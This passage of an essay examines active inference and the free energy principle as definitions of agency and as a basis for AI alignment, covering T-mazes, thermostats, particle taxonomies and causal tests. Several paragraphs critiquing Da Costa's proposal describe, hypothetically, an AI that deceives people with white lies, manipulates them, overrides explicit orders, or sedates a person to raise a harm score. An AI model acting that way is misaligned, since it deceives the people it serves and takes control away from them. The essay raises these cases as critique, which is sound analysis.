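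The maze also shows that the information term can be a rough substitute for the value of information. In Levine's version, the cue and the arms each carry a bonus of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, for revealing where the reward is, which is enough to break the tie between leaving the middle and staying there. But if leaving cost $2, an agent that scores fixed sequences of moves would stay, because its two moves could earn at most 1.39 nats. It would stay even though the information is worth $1,000 to an agent that plans to use it.

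### Well-being as model evidence

In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa and colleagues apply the idea that a world model contains preferences to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions. They define an agent's well-being at time $t$ as the log evidence for its model,

$$\text{well-being}(t) = \log P(d),$$

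where $d$ is the data the agent has in mind at that time. Harm is the same quantity with the sign reversed. In the cold room, shivering is a harm of 1.35 nats and being comfortable a harm of 0.30.

Being aligned with someone then means behaving as that person's model says things should behave. An AI assistant would infer the person's model from what they observe and do, and act to fulfil the preferences in it. Da Costa and colleagues illustrate this with Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Their robot cares about a single external variable, the person's harm $h$, and minimises

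$$G = D_{KL}\big[P(h \mid a,d)\,\|\,P(h \mid d)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(o \mid h,d)\big].$$

The designer chooses the preferred distribution $P(h \mid d)$ so that low harm is more probable than high harm. The second term is ambiguity, which gives the robot a reason to ask how the person is. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that the robot would learn Asimov's other two laws from this one, because disobeying people harms them and a robot that no longer exists can't help anyone.

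The tea and coffee problem is more serious when the outcomes are levels of harm. Suppose the designer gives low harm a probability of 0.9 and high harm 0.1. An action that guarantees low harm has a risk of $-\log 0.9$, about 0.11 nats. An action with a one in ten chance of high harm has a risk of zero, so if the two actions have equal ambiguity, the robot prefers the second. To prevent this, the designer could make the probability of high harm negligible, but making low harm more probable than high harm isn't enough.

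Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a rock at rest conforms to everyone's model of rocks without being helpful. They also note that a system that understands people well could use that to manipulate them, and that even a benevolent one might deceive people for their own good, as with white lies. It might also override explicit orders when it judged that people would be better off, so Da Costa and colleagues suggest limiting what such systems can do until the systems understand people well enough. They present the laws as an illustration and say that anything beyond toy examples is a long way off.

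The definition also does not specify how the robot should reduce harm. The robot could heat the room, which would lower the harm from 1.35 to 0.30. Or it could persuade the person to expect a cold room with probability 0.8. The probability of shivering would then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the harm would again be 0.30.

### Expecting something and wanting it

Da Costa and colleagues state that in active inference "expectations are preferences". An obvious objection is that people expect many things they don't want, such as pain at the dentist's. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on diagnosing agency in AI systems, gives the usual reply, which is that the framework separates beliefs from desires. Beliefs are probabilities for the hidden states of the world, and preferences are a separate set of probabilities for outcomes. A patient can predict pain under every available action and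 still have a preference distribution that gives pain a low probability.

I think this reply works for the decision algorithm, which uses separate prediction and preference models. It works less well for the definition of well-being, which scores the data against a single model. Someone who has been in pain for years and has come to expect it would have a low harm score. If only the preference part of the model were scored, well-being would be the log preference for what happened, which is a utility function.

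In the podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan raises a related objection. When the world doesn't match someone's beliefs, they should change the beliefs, but when it doesn't match their desires, they try to change the world. Filan asks how one process of reducing prediction error can do both. Kulveit, an alignment researcher who has written with Da Costa, answers that some predictions are fixed. For example, evolution set the prediction of a normal body temperature, which doesn't change however cold the person gets, so they have to act. The technical term for these predictions is "fixed priors", which Kulveit calls unfortunate terminology.

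Filan then asks why someone who predicts holding a cup doesn't just look at a picture of their hand holding one. Kulveit replies that convincing pictures are rare, and that people do fall for good illusions. In a well-known experiment, they come to treat a rubber hand as their own. Kulveit also expects some wishful thinking if the same machinery handles goals and predictions, since people would have trouble telling what they hope for from what they expect. With this reply, Kulveit turns part of the objection into a claim about human psychology, but also concedes that the fixed predictions function as desires.

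### Counting the evidence

Another objection is that log evidence usually falls as data accumulate. Suppose someone watches flips of a fair coin and has a perfectly accurate model of it. After 10 flips the log evidence is $10 \log \tfrac12 = -6.9$ nats, and after 20 flips it is −13.9. By the definition, harm has doubled, although nothing bad has happened.

One reply is that the definition refers to the data the agent has in mind at a given time, which need not be its whole history, so one could use a fixed window or an average per observation. Another is that when a robot compares actions over the same period, the extra harm would often be the same for each and so cancel out.

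The cancellation fails when an action changes how much the person observes. A robot that stopped the person from watching the last ten flips would raise the total log evidence by 6.9 nats, and sedating the person could raise it further. Averaging removes this incentive but leaves another, because predictability counts as well-being unless the person's model implies otherwise. For example, a coin that always lands heads, watched by someone who is certain that it will, has a log evidence of zero, the highest possible score. Comparisons between people are also difficult, because someone who takes in more detail will tend to have lower log evidence. This matters for the version of the First Law that covers several people and treats their well-being equally.

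### Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour

The alignment proposal also requires an AI system to infer a person's model by observing them. Levine points out that without further assumptions, behaviour alone doesn't determine both what an agent believes and what it wants, even in principle. If the goal is known, one can sometimes recover the beliefs, as in recent theorems about causal models.

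The person choosing between the boiler and the jumper shows why. With warmth worth 10 and a boiler that works nine times in ten, the boiler scored 7 and the jumper 6. Someone who believes the boiler works only seven times in ten, but values warmth at 30, also chooses the boiler, which scores 0.7 × 30 − 2 = 19, while the jumper scores 0.6 × 30 = 18. An assistant that sees only the choice can't tell whether to correct a belief about the boiler or treat warmth as urgent.

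Da Costa and colleagues suggest two ways to narrow the possibilities. The system could assume that the person's model resembles its own, which simplifies the problem but is risky because an AI system and a human might differ greatly. It could also ask the person questions, but the answers would help only to the extent that the system had a reliable account of how people's answers relate to their beliefs and wishes.

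## Whether the definition can be tested and what it excludes

Critics of the free energy principle often complain both that no observation could show it to be false and that it applies to so many things that calling one of them an agent conveys very little. The usual answer to the first complaint makes the second more serious.

### Could anything show it to be false?

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, calls the free energy principle "an unfalsifiable tautology" in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, and notes that its proponents agree. His objection is that the principle isn't useful in the way some other tautologies are. Noether's theorem, which ties each symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity, is also a mathematical truth that no experiment could overturn, but physicists can hardly avoid using it. Thinking of a thermostat as a feedback controller, for example,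 makes it easy to work out what happens if its spring sticks a little, or if two thermostats share a heater that needs a signal from both. This is harder if one thinks of the thermostat as predicting a constant temperature and acting to make the prediction true.

Byrnes also has a way to catch overstated claims, such as the claim in some papers that an organism learns a model of its environment in order to minimise free energy. A simple organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment would have nothing to learn and no machinery for learning, but the free energy principle would still apply to it because it keeps itself intact. The claim that an organism learns a model is therefore a separate hypothesis rather than a consequence of the principle, and it may be false of a particular organism.

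Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, accepts that the free energy principle has no empirical content of its own but argues that this is not a flaw. Andrews separates a model's mathematical structure from the interpretation a scientist gives it. For example, Alfred Lotka proposed a set of equations for chemical reactions in 1910, and Vito Volterra used equivalent equations for fish in the Adriatic in 1926. We can ask whether the equations fit the chemicals or the fish, but not whether they are true by themselves. Andrews says the free energy principle is the same kind of structure, so demanding that it be falsifiable is a category mistake. Experiments can test only the models that researchers build with it.

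Proponents largely accept this division. Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, reports that Friston treats the principle as mathematics, whereas active inference is a theory of how brains work and can be wrong. Kearney also mentions the worry that active inference's predictions are too similar to those of other theories for an experiment to distinguish them.

In the 2025 revision of their alignment paper, Da Costa and colleagues say that their opening tautology "underwrites all that follows". The later steps add assumptions that can fail, as the disputes over Markov blankets showed, but such a failure means only that a theorem doesn't apply to that system.

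Andrews's defence creates a problem for anyone who wants a definition of agency. If the formalism is empty, then saying that something minimises free energy only describes a modeller's choice. Andrews makes this point about the claim that a system is alive if and only if its active inference entails a generative model. Once a scientist decides to model a system this way, it has a generative model by assumption, and we learn nothing about its measurable properties. The same would apply to a claim that the system is an agent.

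### Cultured neurons and arcade games

Particular models can still fail, and the most direct test so far used living neurons. In 2023 Takuya Isomura and colleagues grew networks of rat cortical neurons in dishes and stimulated them through 32 electrodes, with patterns mixed from two hidden sources. With repeated stimulation, neurons began to respond selectively to one source or the other. The team inferred the network's generative model from the recordings and used it to predict how the network's connections would change if it were reducing variational free energy. The connections changed as predicted. Drugs that raised or lowered the network's excitability disrupted its inference of the sources in a way that matched a change in prior beliefs.

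If the neurons had failed to separate the sources, or their connections had changed in some other way, that would have counted against the team's model of these networks. It would not have refuted the principle, because a very wide range of systems minimise free energy under some model. Andrews explains that, under certain assumptions, any decision procedure that minimises a loss is optimal for some set of prior beliefs, a result called the complete class theorem. A rival theory with the same rule for changing connections would have made the same prediction.

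*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* cites another experiment, DishBrain, in which human or rodent neurons on an electrode array played a simulated game of Pong. The experimenters gave the neurons predictable stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss, and reported apparent learning within five minutes of play. This result fits the idea that neurons act to avoid surprise, but it also fits the simpler idea that unpredictable stimulation disrupts whatever the network was just doing, so only successful patterns of activity survive.

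The evidence from AI is the arcade-game program that Da Costa and colleagues cite to show that their approach is practical. *AXIOM* (2025) describes it as a fully Bayesian agent that works from raw pixels, represents the screen as a set of objects, and expands its model as the game gets more complicated. It uses no neural networks. Limited to 10,000 steps of play, it learned more efficiently than the deep reinforcement learning programs it was compared with, and its world models had about a tenth as many parameters as standard ones.

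AXIOM's win is evidence that agents with explicit Bayesian models can compete on such games, and a loss would have been evidence against this. Neither result has much bearing on what an agent is. AXIOM starts with the assumption that the world consists of interacting objects, and a reward maximiser given the same assumption might learn just as fast. Showing that expected free energy contributed to the win would require comparing AXIOM with a version that plans for reward alone.

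### A stone, a thermostat and a person

A definition of agency doesn't have to be falsifiable, but it does have to separate agents from non-agents correctly. A commenter under Byrnes's post, whom another reader identifies as the Bayesian modeller Jeff Beck, argues that proponents embrace the tautology because they want a definition. The commenter says they want to define in physical terms what a thing is, then what a belief is, and eventually what separates life from non-life. Byrnes replies that he would be interested to see a definition that counts a person as an agent but not a rock or a flame.

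In *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?*, a Machine Learning Street Talk interview released in January 2026, Beck says that for a purist about the free energy principle, there is "nothing structurally distinct" between how one models an agent and how one models an object, only differences of degree. Beck says a rock is an agent if an agent is anything that executes a policy, meaning any rule that turns inputs into outputs. But Beck thinks planning and considering alternatives distinguish agents, and that these are hard to detect from outside. Beck suggests fitting both a plain input-output function and a planner to the behaviour. If the function needs a huge number of parameters and the planner needs only 40, one may as well call the thing an agent.

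By the standard of Da Costa's 2021 theorem, a stone's core encodes a belief about the air around it. In this example of the theorem's three-variable system, the external variable is the air temperature, the boundary is the temperature of the stone's surface, and the internal variable is the temperature of its core. The off-diagonal entries of the matrix become −1, so that warm air goes with a warm core. If the surface is 4 degrees above its average, then the air and the core are each 2 degrees above theirs, on average. The core's average temperature for a given surface temperature therefore determines the air's, which is what the theorem means by encoding a belief.

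A simple thermostat does worse than the stone. Suppose its internal state is an electrical contact that closes whenever the sensor reads below 20 degrees. The contact is closed at readings of both 15 and 17 degrees, but the room is colder when the reading is 15. Two boundary states therefore share an internal state but imply different external states, which the theorem rules out. A digital thermostat that stores its reading meets this condition. Giving the simple thermostat a coarser belief, such as "below 20 degrees", would not help, because the theorem requires the internal state to determine the external average.

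The condition was supposed to connect physics to belief. It holds for an idealised stone but fails for a working control device. Nobody has checked whether it holds for a person, the clearest example of an agent. Researchers usually assume it does, which is plausible for some parts of the brain and some features of the world.

The philosopher Kathryn Nave argues in *A Drive to Survive* (2025) that the framework misses what is special about living agents. Unlike a stone, which lasts by staying as it is, an organism must constantly rebuild itself from new material or die. Describing both as keeping to their characteristic states leaves out this difference, which Nave considers the source of an organism's purposes. Part of her objection doesn't apply to newer versions of the theory, which no longer require a steady state. They still require the rules of motion to stay fixed over the period under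 study, which is harder to defend for something that grows and repairs itself. Nave's criterion would exclude stones and thermostats, but also any robot that can't rebuild itself.

### Sorting particles into kinds

Da Costa responds to the charge that the definition is too broad by pointing to the theory's subdivisions. Anything with a Markov blanket counts as a "particle", including planets and people, but only some particles resemble agents. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) classifies particles by whether they act on their surroundings, whether random noise affects them, and how their actions affect their own internal states. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) adds particles that have beliefs about their own beliefs. It also drops the earlier papers' view that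 every particle has beliefs by definition.

| Kind of particle | What it requires | Stone | Digital thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Boundary variables that affect the outside and that the outside doesn't directly affect | Only on a looser definition | Yes |
| Conservative | Negligible random noise in the particle's own motion | Yes | Yes |
| Cognitive | For each boundary history, the most likely internal history encodes the correct belief about the outside | Yes, if idealised | Yes, if it stores its reading |
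| Strange | Conservative, with actions that reach the inside only by way of the senses | No | Yes |
| Active metacognitive | A second blanket inside the first, around a part that holds beliefs about the particle's other beliefs and can alter them | No | Not normally |

Whether a stone has active variables depends on the paper's definition. Suppose its boundary consists of an outer skin and a layer just beneath. Da Costa and colleagues define active variables as boundary variables that the outside doesn't directly influence, so the lower layer counts as active. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa also require active variables to influence the outside directly, which the lower layer doesn't do.

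Friston and colleagues suggest that strange particles may be apt for describing sentient behaviour. Nothing inside a strange particle registers its actions directly, so it has to infer them from what it senses, as it infers everything else. This condition excludes the stone, because the stone's lower layer, if it counts as active at all, touches the core. But it includes the thermostat, because the relay affects the controller only by switching the heater, which warms the room and then the sensor. If a wire also carried a signal of the relay's position back to the controller, the thermostat would become an ordinary particle, unless the modeller decided to call the wire a sensor, in which case it would still be strange.

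People are also hard to classify. Motor neurons, which carry commands to the muscles, also have branches that run back to other cells in the spinal cord. If those cells count as internal, a person's actions directly affect their internal states, and the person doesn't count as strange.

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa agree that a particle can be strange without knowing that it is the one acting. They quote the earlier paper's example of a fish that believes the water just happens to carry it towards food. They define agency in a minimal sense as having active paths that depend on internal ones. The fish meets this definition, as does a thermostat, but the fish doesn't know that it is moving itself. To know this, it would need beliefs about its own internal states and how they lead to its actions. Active metacognitive particles can form such beliefs. They can also perform "mental actions", such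 as giving more weight to some of their beliefs, which Sandved-Smith and Da Costa compare to attention.

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa propose that a belief of this kind is the particle's sense of agency. This is an interpretation of the mathematics, and engineers have already built systems that come close to satisfying it. Some navigation systems, for instance, estimate how reliable their own position estimates are and adjust those position estimates accordingly, but few people would say these systems have a sense of agency.

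To classify a real system, a researcher has to check the conditions on what influences what and the conditions on belief. For a device, the conditions on influence are fairly easy to check by disturbing one part and seeing which others respond directly. The conditions on belief are much harder to check because they concern the probability of an external history given the whole history of the boundary. A person's boundary goes through any particular history only once, so that probability cannot be estimated from repetitions. The researcher has to assume a model of the person, and the classification then depends on that model. In a simulation, all the conditions can be checked because the researcher wrote the equations.

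### Rewiring the thermostat

Researchers in AI alignment have proposed definitions that exclude more systems. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will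 choose left. The mouse should also switch to left if the cheese stays where it was but the experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. With enough such experiments, the algorithms can identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

Levine applies the same idea to the thermostat by connecting its output to an air conditioner. When the room gets cold, the thermostat still sends its signal for heat, which now turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. A person in the room who was told about the new wiring would turn the air conditioner off.

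Kenton and colleagues also conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but they count the thermostat together with its design process as one, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Similarly, a program trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen is generally not an agent on their definition, but the training process is.

This definition also leaves some decisions to the modeller. The mouse has to be aware of the change, and it isn't always clear what counts as awareness. Many thermostats have a switch for heating or cooling, and flipping it could be seen as either informing the thermostat about the air conditioner or redesigning it. Kenton and colleagues require the modeller to specify in advance how to set and measure each variable, so the modeller decides which it is. Once that is done, the definition can be tested by experiment,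 and both the stone and the unmodified thermostat fail the test.

In the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. A human has more agency than a fish, and a fish has more than a thermostat. They list about ten dimensions of agency and call adaptation the most important feature. Separation from the environment, which a Markov blanket describes, is only one of these dimensions.

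Causal definitions of agency can become trivial too. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) study when a group of agents counts as a single agent. They point out that every variable in a causal model is a perfectly rational agent if its utility is constant, because whatever it does is then optimal. They therefore define a "non-trivial" agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two settings of the surrounding mechanisms.

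Da Costa's derivation has the same weakness, because it takes the preferences from the system's own behaviour, as the heater calculation showed. A similar remedy could apply. One would estimate a system's preference distribution under one set of conditions, hold it fixed, change what the actions do, tell the system about the change if possible, and check whether it still minimises expected free energy. A thermostat that seemed to prefer warmth would fail this test once it was connected to the air conditioner. However, the derivation doesn't require a system to pass.

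The causal approach also offers a reason to think that agents have world models, which active inference assumes. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about an agent with a known utility function that faces many altered versions of its environment and is told each time what has changed. If the agent always responds optimally, one can work out the causal structure of the parts of the environment that matter to it from its behaviour alone. If it responds nearly optimally, one can work out an approximate version. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that its utility depends on, and it doesn't show that the agent represents the causal model internally.

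### Measuring agency in bits

In April 2026 Wilson and colleagues, in *Active Inference*, proposed using the framework to measure agency in AI systems. They require an agent's actions to be intentional, rational and explainable. Their measure is "empowerment", the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation:

$$\text{Empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; O).$$

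Wilson and colleagues compute empowerment for a version of the T-maze with three actions: left, right and the cue. The agent doesn't know which arm holds cheese and which holds a shock, and either arm traps it. At the start, left and right have the same predicted results, so the agent effectively has two options and its empowerment is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. After the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, which gives $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. In either arm, nothing the agent does makes any difference, so its empowerment is zero. They describe these three situations as intermediate, high and low agency, respectively.

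The same agent passes through all three levels in two moves, and it has the least agency once it has reached the cheese. So empowerment measures the agent's situation at least as much as the kind of system it is. Empowerment also depends on how the modeller lists the observations. Wilson and colleagues report that in a standard software version of the maze, which has 24 possible observations, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start, so they designed a smaller maze.

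A thermostat whose heater reliably raises or lowers the next reading has an empowerment of 1 bit, the same as the agent at the start of the maze. It still has 1 bit when connected to the air conditioner, because its two actions still have different results. Empowerment therefore misses the failure that the causal test detects.

Wilson and colleagues nevertheless draw conclusions for AI governance. They say that systems with no empowerment respond only to physical constraints, while highly empowered ones need social or normative influence on their preferences. Their evidence comes from a simulated maze in which they set the agent's beliefs by hand, and they don't measure any deployed AI system. A capable AI system in a restricted test environment would score low on empowerment because of the restrictions, so its score would be of little use in deciding how to govern it after release.
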